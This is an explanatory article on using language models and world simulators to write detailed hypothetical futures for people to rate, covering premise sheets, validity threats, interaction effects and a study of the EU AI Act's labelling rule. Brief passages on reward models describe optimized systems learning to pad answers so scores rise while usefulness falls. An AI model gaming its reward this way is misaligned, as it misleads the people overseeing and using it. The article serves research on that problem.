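# Generating detailed hypothetical futures with language models and world simulators for human rating

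## Why people are asked to rate generated futures

Researchers ask people to rate generated futures to find out what people think of circumstances nobody has yet lived through. A researcher chooses a way the future might differ from the present, such as a new law or a new kind of machine, uses a generative model to produce a detailed account of life with it, and asks people how good or bad that life would be. Governments and companies can use the answers when deciding what to permit or build. Engineers can also use them to train AI systems, whose goals they often cannot write as a formula.

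People are asked to rate generated futures because the ordinary evidence about human values, which comes from what people choose, rate or demonstrate, mostly concerns situations they already know. Different sets of values can fit this evidence equally well and still imply different judgments about unfamiliar situations.

### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can produce a letter, a news report or a long story by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far. A world simulator instead computes what happens next from a current state and an action, so a person can steer it while it runs. A world model is a world simulator that a neural network has learned from data, whereas older simulators used rules that programmers wrote. Simulators produce trajectories,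 which are sequences of states and actions over time.

A language model or a world simulator can generate a future. The generator starts from a premise (a short statement of what is different) and produces a scenario (a detailed account in words, images, video or interactive form). One premise can have many versions, each called a telling.

A rater is a person who reads, watches or explores a scenario and records a judgment of it. A reward model is a model that learns from such judgments to predict how people would rate cases they have not seen. Developers usually train one on comparisons. As *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes, they often reduce raters' rankings to pairs, one item chosen and one rejected, and discard how strong the preference was. The model gives each item a score r, and in the usual formulation the probability that a rater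 prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, the rater has about an 88 percent chance of picking it. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted odds fit the recorded choices. This procedure does not determine the scores of cases unlike the ones the raters saw.

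### The gap in ordinary feedback

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. The conductor of a train can let it continue along its track or divert it to a second one, and there may be people on either track. A consequentialist judges an act by its results and wants the fewest people hurt, while a deontologist judges it by whether it follows moral rules, here the rule against harming someone by diverting the train.

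Suppose a machine has to learn which of the two theories a person holds, and the person has labeled only common cases, where either one track is empty or there are fewer people on the current track than on the other. The numbers below are examples.

| People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 0 | 3 | Continue | Continue |
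| 1 | 5 | Continue | Continue |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Continue |

The theories agree on cases like the first three rows, where the person never has to steer toward a smaller group to spare a larger one. A thousand more labels on such cases would therefore not help distinguish the theories. One careful answer to the last case would, but that case rarely comes up.

Reward models for chatbots have the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that they performed about equally well on familiar kinds of data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Models from different pretraining runs agreed less than models that shared one, so part of each score reflected accidents of training rather than anything raters had expressed. Optimizing a chatbot against one of the models tended to increase the disagreement, because the chatbot became fitted to that particular model.

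*Position* (2026) reports a test of three leading reward models on footage of real robots failing at their tasks. All three gave rising scores throughout the video, including the frames that showed the failure. The models had learned signs of progress that merely accompany success in their training data, and *Position* argues that only explicit examples of bad behavior will teach them to distinguish those signs from actual success.

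Reddy and colleagues propose generating the missing case and asking about it. Their algorithm, ReQueST, does this before any agent acts on the answers. They tested the idea with simulated users, which never hesitate over an unfamiliar question as a person might. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) provides some evidence from people. In that work, a robot starts from a diagnosis of which task features its earlier instruction left open. It then asks people to choose between behaviors and gives an explanation that draws their attention to those features. In simulation and in a user study, the robot recovered the true reward faster than with standard questioning. The tasks involved moving objects on a tabletop, and only a few features mattered. If the diagnosis is wrong, the error also carries over into the robot's starting assumptions.

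A future society can't be described by a short list of features, and people asked about one may not have a settled view of it. Whether people can judge a whole future is a separate question from whether a machine can choose a good one to show them.

### Russell's two films

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks adults have roughly consistent preferences over future lives, though he grants that nobody acts with perfect rationality. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping AI under human control, he notes that people's preferences cover their whole lives and the lives of their descendants, yet they cannot find the right moves in chess. He attributes this failure to the difficulty of the decision. He argues that, in principle, if someone watched two films of lives they might lead, each detailed and broad enough to amount to a virtual experience, they could name the better life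 or say that neither is better.

Russell adds a weaker claim that may matter more in practice. If the aim is only to keep intelligent machines from causing a catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future described in great detail. Raters could do this well even if they were poor at ranking two tolerable futures.

The thought experiment assumes that accurate films exist, but no generator can supply them. A scenario is a guess at how things might go, so a rater may like it for something that would never follow from the premise. Even a sincere and stable preference between two scenarios is therefore only indirect evidence about the futures they are meant to represent.

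It also assumes that the viewer can watch to the end. Russell says that nobody could run the experiment. Real people choose from brief summaries, such as "librarian" or "coal miner", and have to compare two ranges of possible lives, each with its own odds, while assuming that they would make the best of either. He does expect that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the films had filled in every detail. If so, a scenario of a few pages might often be enough. But when the preference depends on how the life turns out, the viewer of a shortened film has to imagine the ending.

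*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies a formal version of this problem. Each data point contains two partial trajectories and a record of which one a human chose. The person may like what happens in the chosen trajectory, or may expect it to lead somewhere good. The first reason is a goal and the second is a belief, which may be false. A system that confuses them will learn the rater's forecasting errors as if they were values.

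Rating a future after watching it to the end has problems too. Russell recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which subjects held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15 degrees. The great majority chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman explains that people remember an experience by its most intense moment and its last moment, and mostly neglect how long it lasted. A rater who has just finished a long scenario might likewise judge it by its most vivid scene and its ending.

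People sometimes do not know what they like. Russell's example is the durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately not tried it, and he could not work out just by thinking whether he would like it. A rater who reads a scenario describing the fruit still has not tasted it, and so may not know either.

### The steps and the constraints

In practice, then, researchers replace Russell's films with something that a model can produce and a rater can get through. The work runs in this order:

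1. Specify the future. Researchers settle the premise and write a premise sheet, which gives the generator the date, place, fixed facts, open questions and things to leave out.
2. Generate the scenario, as text from a language model or as a simulation with artificial agents or an explorable world.
3. Check its internal consistency, meaning the absence of contradictions between its parts.
4. Check its plausibility, meaning the degree to which it could happen given what is known. A plausible future need not be a probable one.
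5. Look for the generator's habits, such as themes and endings that come back whatever the premise, and reduce them.
6. Fit the study to the raters' attention and the budget, and collect the ratings.
7. Use the ratings, either to inform a decision or to train a reward model.

Five constraints recur throughout: cost, consistency, plausibility, the generator's bias and the raters' attention. Easing one often tightens another. For example, a study with ten premises, five tellings of each and twenty people reading every telling needs 250 hours of raters' time if each reading takes fifteen minutes. Using one telling per premise would cut that to 50 hours, but then nobody could tell whether the raters disliked the premise or only that telling of it.

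Length involves a similar trade-off. A longer scenario comes closer to Russell's film but has more room for contradictions and takes more effort to rate. Raters' judgments are already unsteady. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that change them, and warns that raters tend to find longer answers more helpful and may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Raters could overrate a long, polished scenario for both reasons.

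Requiring plausibility conflicts with the purpose of generating unfamiliar cases. Reddy and colleagues use a setting that controls how realistic a hypothetical case must be. Without any pressure toward realism, the cases can become incomprehensible to the user and unlikely to arise, but too much pressure keeps the search from reaching the interesting ones.

The generator's bias is probably the easiest of the five to miss, because a rater sees only the finished scenario. If a language model gave every story about surveillance a brave journalist and a hopeful last scene, the ratings of surveillance would partly reflect that last scene, and adding more raters would not correct them.

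### Two uses of the ratings

How much these faults matter depends on how the ratings are used. One use is to learn what people think of a policy or technology before it arrives. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes experiments that place participants in controlled simulations of possible futures and record their attitudes and behavior. The proposal is motivated by the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape early on, when society knows least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have formed around the technology and are hard to change.

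Their main example is their own research on self-driving cars, which began with short written scenarios about unavoidable accidents. As citizens, participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they wanted cars to put the passengers first. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from people around the world, and the researchers say this work has informed policy recommendations and legislation. Generative models can now write the scenarios for such studies, as in Barnett and colleagues' work on how people perceive the effects of regulation.

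For this use, the ratings have to describe the participants' reactions fairly and support a comparison between options. This is hard because, as Rahwan and colleagues point out, people have trouble predicting their own future emotions even in situations they know well, and the results can't yet be checked against a real world. Still, a policymaker can read the scenarios, notice a silly one and weigh the ratings against other evidence. Disagreement among raters is also a useful finding, as it was with the citizens and the consumers.

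The other use is to train a system that will act on the ratings. Russell describes something like this in a passage that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, for the magazine *Noema*. He says machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete. The standard has to be much stricter for this use, because an optimizing system searches for whatever scores highest, and the highest scores may be mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that raters judge one range of cases, and optimization then moves the system into another, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If raters happened to favor longer answers, the system can learn to pad its answers, which makes them less useful even as their scores keep rising.

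A system that infers what people want from their ratings can also go wrong by modeling the raters inaccurately. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that small biases, if an adversary chooses them, can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. This gives some reason to think that better studies of raters would make inferred rewards more accurate, provided the assumptions hold for people judging unfamiliar futures.

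Predicting held-out ratings is only the easier test of a reward model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates it from a harder test, in which the prompts, response styles and labeling rules all come from domains absent from training. The equivalent for rated futures would be to train on some premises and test on very different ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites work that would also judge a reward model by whether the systems trained on it behave better.

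The same bias in ratings can be harmless in a survey but serious in a system that plans by maximizing predicted ratings. Suppose raters give every scenario with a hopeful ending one extra point. If a survey compares two policies and all the scenarios end hopefully, the extra point cancels out. But the planning system could raise any plan's predicted rating by adding a hopeful ending.

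## Specifying the future to be generated

The generator or the rater will fill in whatever researchers leave out of a premise. Researchers use the premise sheet to decide which details to settle themselves. Before writing one, they need to know what kind of question their scenarios should answer.

### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

Futures studies, the academic field that examines possible futures, has several ways of sorting scenarios. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts them by what the user wants to know: what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative), or how to reach a chosen target (normative).

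An invented example is a coastal city in 2075 where most residents do no paid work and an AI system allocates housing and care. A predictive study would estimate how likely such a city is. An explorative study would assume it exists and work out what life there could be like. A normative study would start from a goal, such as decent housing for everyone, and work backward to the steps that could achieve it.

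A rating study needs explorative scenarios rather than predictive or normative ones. Nobody can forecast a city 50 years ahead in enough detail to rate, and a study limited to likely futures would miss the unlikely ones that raters might find catastrophic. In a normative study, the researchers have already judged the target future to be good, but the raters are there to make that judgment.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* that asked teams to describe the world of 2045. Entries had to follow a normative premise in which artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, there had been no major wars, and the world was not dystopian. This premise suited a contest meant to produce hopeful visions, but if raters scored the entries, high scores would partly reflect the ban on dystopias.

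A request can also steer stories toward bad outcomes. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) consider explorative scenarios the most suitable for anticipating the effects of AI. They asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could create risks or negative impacts for the news. This is a sensible way to collect possible harms, but ratings of the stories could not show whether people would like the technology overall, because the request ruled out good outcomes.

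### What goes on a premise sheet

Both tasks are still useful models for the form of a premise sheet. Kieslich and colleagues asked for a setting five years ahead in the writer's own society, characters with goals, and a plot that leads to some impact. The Future of Life Institute asked for two day-in-the-life accounts of 750 to 1,000 words each. It also asked for a timeline with two events and one data point for every year from 2022 to 2045, so entrants had to explain how their world came about.

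A premise sheet for the 2075 city might look like this. All of its details are invented.

| Entry | The 2075 city |
|---|---|
| Date and place | An ordinary week in March 2075, in a coastal city of 600,000 people |
| What has changed | Four in five adults do no paid work. An AI system decides which home each household gets and how many hours of care each sick, old or disabled resident gets. |
| What stays fixed | The country holds free elections. The city council sets the system's rules and can replace it. Every adult receives the same income, which covers everything except housing and care. Residents can appeal to a panel of people. Life spans are close to today's. |
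| Whose life | One resident, whom the researchers draw by lot from a list of twelve people of different ages, households and states of health |
| What the generator may invent | Names, streets, relationships, the week's events, the system's individual decisions, how well they turn out and how residents feel about them |
| What to leave out | A narrator's verdict on the city, other inventions that would change life as much, and real politicians and companies |

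The choice of resident matters because a man who has just moved into a sunny apartment would give a very different picture of the city from a woman whose father has lost half his care hours. If researchers leave that choice to the generator, it may pick whoever makes the best story. Researchers also have to tell raters whether to judge the resident's life or the city as a whole.

The harder choice is whether researchers or the generator should determine how well the AI system works. The sheet above leaves this to the generator, so the average rating will depend on how often the generator depicts the system making good decisions. Researchers could instead set the system's error rate themselves. They would then learn what people think of a city with a competent allocator, but not whether a real one would be competent. If the aim is to learn about values, setting the error rate is probably better,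 perhaps at two or three levels.

### What readers fill in

Whoever writes a premise sheet has to anticipate what raters will assume, as well as what the generator will fill in. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows how much readers infer from a single fact. In one experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten background facts that the shortest version of the text didn't mention. Among readers of that version, the answers to all ten differed depending on whether the country was described as a democracy. Those told it was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any of these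 guesses could have changed their support for an attack.

Telling readers to treat the situation as a general one did not help. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but large differences remained on region, religion and oil reserves. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a fragile democracy survived. An officer shot the president. In one version the president died and the military took over, and in the other the president lived and the democracy survived.

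Readers of the 2075 premise might likewise take an AI system that hands out homes as a sign of dictatorship, so the sheet mentions free elections. To compare the AI system with human officials, researchers could add that the council once had money to install the system in half the city's districts and chose them by lottery. Raters would then have little reason to think that the districts had differed beforehand. Researchers should state the odds in any such lottery. When Dafoe and colleagues used one in a study of workplace childcare, readers' guesses about the employer still differed somewhat between winners and losers, possibly because the text gave no odds and the winners assumed that the employer offered more places.

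Researchers can't fix every detail, because long descriptions tire readers and some combinations of details are hard to believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses sharia law in criminal trials. Fixing a consequence of the premise is also a mistake. If the sheet held loneliness at today's level, the ratings would not reflect any loneliness caused by the loss of work. A detail therefore belongs among the fixed facts if raters would otherwise guess it from the premise, the guess could change their rating, and the premise would not itself cause the detail.

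Rahwan and colleagues warn that when a short description leaves out context, some participants will fill it in from science fiction they know, so they recommend giving as much context as possible. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) provides some indirect evidence. Across four studies with 952 participants, it examined reactions to a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer or another medium, and found that familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. Participants may have filled in details from fiction, or people who enjoy science fiction may simply be more open to new technology. Either way, researchers should record how much science fiction their raters read and watch, because a panel of enthusiasts could give a misleading average. Generators also reproduce stock plots from the same fiction.

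### Three threats to validity

Even a careful premise sheet can't guarantee that raters' reactions will match people's reactions to the real future. Experimenters normally want their findings to hold outside the laboratory, and they worry that the findings will become less accurate as the world changes. Rahwan and colleagues point out that experiments about future technology reverse this worry. The future being studied doesn't exist yet, so researchers can only hope that their findings will become accurate later. The findings may not become accurate if people today react differently from future people, the technology turns out differently, or society changes.

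People today have to imagine how they would react to an unfamiliar technology in an unfamiliar setting, and those reactions may not be settled. NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* describes a 2008 citizens' forum on technologies that would improve human abilities. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82 percent before deliberation to 66 percent afterward.

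Residents of the 2075 city would also have grown up without expecting a job, so they might not feel the loss that a rater with a career imagines. This gap is a source of error if researchers want to predict whether the residents will be content. If they want to know what people today value, the rater's reaction is the data they need, although it may still rest on a false belief about how idleness feels.

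A technology can develop differently from the version people were asked about. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with using nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to enhance their mental abilities. People may have answered sincerely, but nanotechnology has not developed in that direction, so Rahwan and colleagues conclude that the questions had low validity. Similarly, allocation in 2075 could involve dozens of competing AI agents that bargain on behalf of households, and ratings of a single city-run system would then be of little use.

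Social changes can alter people's attitudes to a technology even if the technology develops as expected. The COVID-19 pandemic made people more accepting of care robots, and changes in religiosity can affect attitudes to assisted reproduction. Researchers can describe a new social setting on the premise sheet, but reading about a pandemic may not affect raters' attitudes the way living through one would.

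### Which futures the advice excludes

Rahwan and colleagues think that more immersive simulations mostly address the problem of present people's reactions. For the other two problems, they advise choosing a suitable topic. They suggest studying technologies at technology readiness level 4 or above, which means that at least a small prototype exists. NASA developed this scale to measure a technology's maturity. It runs from level 1, where scientists have observed only the basic principles, to level 9, where the technology has worked in the setting where people will use it.

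They also recommend effects that appear soon after a technology arrives. An experiment can measure whether people accept parents choosing an embryo for its traits, but can hardly measure how those choices would change the stigma attached to the rejected traits over many years. Finally, they prefer changes of moderate size, comparable to credit cards, text messaging or in-vitro fertilization. Their example of an unsuitable topic comes from Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which free supersonic flying cars lead to the collapse of nation states. Such cars are far from existing, their political effects would take years or generations to appear, and participants would have to imagine a world in which almost everything had changed.

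The 2075 city is nearly as unsuitable. Its effects would take decades to develop, and the end of most paid work would change family life, education and politics at once. Yet futures with changes this large matter most for powerful AI. Russell hoped, more modestly, that people could recognize a catastrophe if they saw it in detail, but catastrophes are not moderate changes, and many are not close to anything that exists as a prototype.

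Asking raters a conditional question removes part of the conflict. Rahwan and colleagues want to predict how people will respond to a technology when it comes, so a wrong guess about the technology spoils the prediction. A rater can instead judge how good life would be if the city were as described, and that judgment does not become wrong because 2075 turns out differently. Someone still has to test whether the scenario could plausibly follow from the premise. The conditional question also doesn't make it easier to imagine a life in which so much has changed.

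### Breaking a large change into parts

Rahwan and colleagues propose that researchers continue to study AI but divide it into narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or autonomous medical triage, much as an earlier researcher might have studied social media instead of the whole internet. This approach has a good record. About a decade ago, experiments found that people cooperated less with benevolent machines than with other people, because they considered it acceptable to exploit a machine. That finding is more relevant now that people routinely deal with AI agents. *Concept 2*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a more recent case, in which research suggested that tax fraud would probably increase when people can delegate tasks to AI agents.

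Applied to the 2075 city, the approach would produce one study of life without paid work and another of an AI system that allocates housing and care. Suppose raters compared each version with today, and gave these invented scores:

| | Housing and care as today | AI system allocates both |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults have paid jobs | 0 | −1 |
| Most adults have no paid job | +2 | −6 |

Adding the separate results gives +1, a slight improvement on the present, but raters who saw the whole city gave it −6. The difference of −7 is the interaction between the two changes:

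interaction = score of both together − score of no paid work − score of AI allocation = −6 − 2 + 1 = −7

An interaction like this could arise because a resident with wages who dislikes the assigned apartment can rent another one, while a resident whose income excludes housing has to stay or appeal. Neither separate study would include anyone in the second resident's position.

Economists have analyzed the same problem in public policy. Hoehn and Randall (1982) proved in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Program Benefits in a Complex Policy Environment* that adding up separately estimated benefits generally gives the wrong total. The sum is too high if the programs are substitutes and too low if each makes the others more valuable. The value of one part also depends on whether it comes before or after the others. In the table, AI allocation lowers the score by 1 point if it arrives while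 people have jobs and by 8 points after the jobs have gone. Hoehn and Randall tested their theory on programs to improve visibility in different regions of the United States and found that treating the programs as independent caused an error large enough to matter economically.

Their proofs concern how much people would pay for things like clean air. With ratings, the scores can fail to add up even when the changes themselves do not interact, because a rater who has already given a low score may have little room on the scale to go lower.

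Some of the worst AI futures people have proposed depend on how changes interact. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) concerns existential risks that arise from incremental AI development. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes scenarios of this type, summarizes them as AI gradually eroding important economic and political systems, which makes society less resilient and collapse more likely. Raters who judged each small step separately might accept all of them. Whether or not these scenarios are right, ratings of the separate steps could not show what people think of the outcome.

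Hoehn and Randall note that a survey can ask people to value a whole package at once, and raters can judge the whole city the same way. But the whole city is the hardest version to imagine. Testing every combination of parts soon takes too much of the raters' time. At twenty raters per version and fifteen minutes per rater, the four versions in the table take 20 hours, while ten separate changes would produce 1,024 versions and take 5,120 hours. Testing only the present, each of the ten changes alone, and each pair of changes would take 56 versions and 280 hours, but it would miss effects that need three changes at once.

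Generating four versions of the 2075 city is feasible. The two with a single change are easier to imagine, so their ratings are probably more reliable, and researchers can compare them with the rating of the version that has both changes. If that version scores far lower than the two single changes together would predict, researchers can ask raters why. An answer such as "she can't move out" would suggest a real interaction between the changes, whereas a vague sense that the city is creepy might mean only that the rater had trouble picturing it.

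## Writing the scenario with a language model

Writing the scenario with a language model in stages lets researchers correct each choice before anything else depends on it. This takes longer than giving the model a finished premise sheet and asking for a whole story, which it would produce within a minute. But the model would then generate the consequences, plot and ending together, and the researchers would see only the result.

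*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in stages to help people write stories about their own lives during a future event. One language model agent writes how the event begins for the person, another predicts its effects, and a third combines the two into a plot. A fourth suggests continuations while the person writes. The researchers tested only the whole system, so they didn't measure how much each stage contributes. The main evidence for working in stages is the faults that appear without them.

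### From premise sheet to finished scenario

Every prompt includes the premise sheet so that the rules of the world stay the same throughout the story. Without it, the generator might write that an unhappy resident of the 2075 city buys a better apartment, which would remove the situation raters are meant to judge.

The prompt should also forbid commentary. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) told their model not to add analysis, state the harm outright, offer solutions or let characters reflect on the implications, because they thought such passages might bias participants. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) supports this concern. It found that model-written arguments for or against an answer to a question changed how plausible people judged the answer to be.

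Researchers next draw up a list of consequences, before anyone thinks about plot. Without a list, the generator may keep repeating the same few consequences. Barnett and colleagues saw this when they asked GPT-4 for ten stories on each of ten broad themes about generative AI in the news. Nine of the ten stories about well-being mentioned mental harm, and none mentioned physical harm. All ten stories about autonomy discussed machine autonomy, and most of the education stories had students learning about fake news.

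For the 2075 city, researchers could ask the model for thirty consequences, repeat the request in several separate conversations, and add whatever the merged list lacks. A scheme of contrasting futures can help them find the gaps. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), which describes novellas about the future written with AI, uses one by the futures scholar Jim Dator. His four types are continued growth, collapse, discipline in the face of scarcity, and a transformation of values. The finished list might include these entries:

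- Nobody loses a home for missing a payment.
- Friends who want to live near each other often can't.
- Some residents learn to describe their symptoms in whatever way brings more care hours.
- Choirs and football clubs are full on weekday afternoons.
- The one adult in five with a job can afford things the neighbors can't.
- The appeals panel has a waiting list of several weeks.

Researchers then draw a few entries by lot for each telling, as they do with the resident, so that the generator doesn't choose them.

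Next comes a timeline, which explains how the city came about and sets when each event of the week happens, so that no consequence appears without a visible cause. Some participants who used the As-If Machine to write about a cyberattack on satellites complained that the story showed their day going wrong without explaining how the attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. For the city, the timeline might record that the council began using the system for housing in 2061 and for care four years later. The reason for the change needs thought, because a bribery scandal among the old housing officials would make the system look good before the story had begun.

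Records of real events can help ground a timeline. *COSMIC 1001* (2026) describes a system that writes news reports from the future of space exploration. It retrieves entries from an archive of past events and adds them to the prompt. It also retrieves science fiction for style, but a rating study should probably omit this step, since the model could copy the genre's stock plots as well as its vocabulary.

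Any error rate set in the premise sheet also belongs in the timeline. Suppose the AI system gets one decision in twenty wrong. If each of five tellings follows a single decision picked at random, the chance that none of them shows an error is 0.95^5, or 77 percent. A generator that chooses the events itself might show an error in nearly every telling, because plots need something to go wrong. Researchers can avoid showing too few or too many errors by placing the main character in a building of forty households, two of which have received a wrong decision.

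The lottery on the premise sheet determines whose life the story follows, but researchers still have to choose what that person sees. Suppose the lottery picks Dorota, who is 52 and lives with her father, a stroke survivor. If the story never leaves her apartment, raters may have little to say about the city. In the As-If Machine's experiment on science funding, 12.8 percent of the criticisms were narrow in this way, coming from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and paid less attention to funding as a policy. Dorota could instead spend an hour in the appeals panel's waiting room and hear about other people's cases.

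The generator then writes the scenes one at a time, using the timeline and what Dorota knows at that point. Concrete details make a scene easier to picture, but readers may also reject them. The science-funding stories all included a 14-month wait for a specialist, which was the second most common thing participants praised and also the second most common thing they criticized. One person found it far too long for the problems in their story. A number like this belongs on the timeline, where someone can check it before the generator uses it in a scene.

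Describing feelings can also cause problems. Early testers of the As-If Machine objected when it completed the words "I was" with an emotion they did not have, so the developers stopped it from describing what users thought or felt. Dorota is not the rater, and the premise sheet lets the generator invent her feelings. But if she calls the system heartless in the last line, she judges it for the raters. A reasonable rule is to let her react to events, such as a cut in her father's care, but leave out her opinion of the city as a whole.

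When researchers ask for a revision, they should give the generator specific faults to fix, such as a passage of commentary or a contradiction of the premise sheet. If they only ask it to improve the story, it may add new events that nobody has checked. They should use the same revision instructions for every telling, because otherwise the tellings they liked least would get the most polish. Contradictions within a long story need separate methods.

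Finally, at least two people read each telling separately and judge whether it shows the consequences drawn for it and keeps to the premise sheet. They should decide beforehand what to do with a telling that fails, or they may keep regenerating it until they get a story they like. A second language model can sort a large batch, but its judgments may differ from people's. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers rated 450 model-written scenarios about the risks of AI agents in their own jobs, and a model rated the full set of 8,356. The workers' scores averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality, while the model's averaged 4.81 and 1.80.

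### Temperature and fresh contexts

The same prompt can produce several tellings of a premise because a language model picks each next word partly at random. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. If a word has probability p_i at temperature 1, then at temperature T the model picks it with probability

P(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the words that could come next. Suppose only three words could complete the sentence "The new apartment was", with the invented probabilities in the row for temperature 1:

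| Temperature | small | bright | damp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 47% | 31% | 22% |

At the lowest temperature, nearly every version of the scenario would have a small apartment. At higher temperatures, more versions would have a damp one, but the model would also be more likely to pick a word that doesn't fit. Barnett and colleagues used 0.7. The As-If Machine draws a new temperature between 0.5 and 1.2 for each suggestion to keep them varied.

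Temperature affects how a model picks each word, so versions of a scenario can differ in every sentence and still share a plot. If a model nearly always ends stories about algorithms with a successful appeal, a slightly higher temperature may only change how it describes the appeal. Sampling different consequences for each version varies the plot more directly.

Each telling should also start in a new conversation that contains the premise sheet, the consequences and the timeline, but none of the earlier tellings. A language model predicts each word from everything in the conversation so far. If Dorota won her appeal in one telling, a second telling in the same conversation might repeat the victory, or reverse it for variety. Five such tellings are not independent samples of what the model writes about the city, so similar ratings for all of them would be weaker evidence about the premise.

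Researchers could probably get a wider spread of stories by asking for five contrasting ones in one conversation. But the share of happy endings would then depend on how the model responds to a request for contrast.

### A transparency law in 117 pairs of stories

Barnett and colleagues showed early on that people can rate futures written by a model. They used the version of GPT-4 available in February 2024. They wanted to know whether people would think Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act reduced the harms of generative AI in the news. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. With some exceptions, it also requires organizations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI produced them.

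Broad themes had given narrow coverage, so the researchers specified the impacts themselves. They took 50, such as clickbait and job loss, from a list that Kieslich and colleagues had compiled from scenarios written by people. For each impact, GPT-4 wrote three stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave it the text of Article 50 and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force. Each of the 150 pairs was written in a separate conversation, with the rewrite following the original.

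Two of the researchers independently checked whether each pair of stories showed the intended impact. A pair passed if both researchers thought it did, or if one thought it did and the other thought it somewhat did. When two of an impact's three pairs passed, GPT-4 wrote the third again. When fewer passed, the researchers dropped the impact.

This left 117 pairs on 39 impacts. Stories about physical harm kept turning into stories about anxiety. The researchers could not get usable stories about discrimination, and they suspect GPT-4's content moderation was the reason. A newer model might manage these topics, but their absence limits the results. For example, the ratings do not cover discrimination, which a legislator would presumably want to know about.

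The 234 raters, all living in the United States, each judged three pairs, and six raters judged each pair. Half read the original first and half read the rewrite first. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on severity, plausibility, magnitude (how many people the harm could affect) and how specific the harm was to vulnerable groups. The changes below come from unrounded averages.

| | Original story | Story with the law | Change |
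|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.66 | 3.27 | −0.38 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | 3.90 | −0.03 |
| Magnitude | 3.79 | 3.56 | −0.23 |
| Specificity to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | 2.93 | −0.13 |

Severity fell in 40 percent of the scenarios. The largest drop, 0.89 points, was in legal rights, but only three pairs remained under that theme, all about copyright. Severity fell by 0.72 points for autonomy and 0.63 for labor, while education, security and social cohesion showed no significant change. Stories about media fatigue became slightly more severe with the law. That may have been chance, though the researchers note that labels give tired readers one more thing to process.

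### What a matched pair isolates

The two stories in a matched pair share their characters, setting and harm. If raters had compared stories about the law with unrelated stories, a likable heroine or a grim last scene in one set could have shifted the averages. Each person also rated both stories in a pair, so differences in how strictly people use the word "severe" largely cancel out. A fall in rated severity should therefore come from something the rewriting changed.

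But the rewriting model determined whether the law worked in the story. In one pair, a reader named Mary felt trapped in partisan news. In the rewrite, an "AI-generated" label prompted her to question what she read and look for opposing arguments by human writers, and the average severity rating fell from 4.67 to 2.67. The raters reacted sensibly to a story in which labels help, but their ratings don't show whether real readers would respond to labels as Mary did, and adding more raters would not change that. A newer model might predict the law's effects better, but raters would still be reacting to its predictions. Barnett and colleagues describe their results as perceptions and say that policy experts need to check whether the effects in the stories are plausible.

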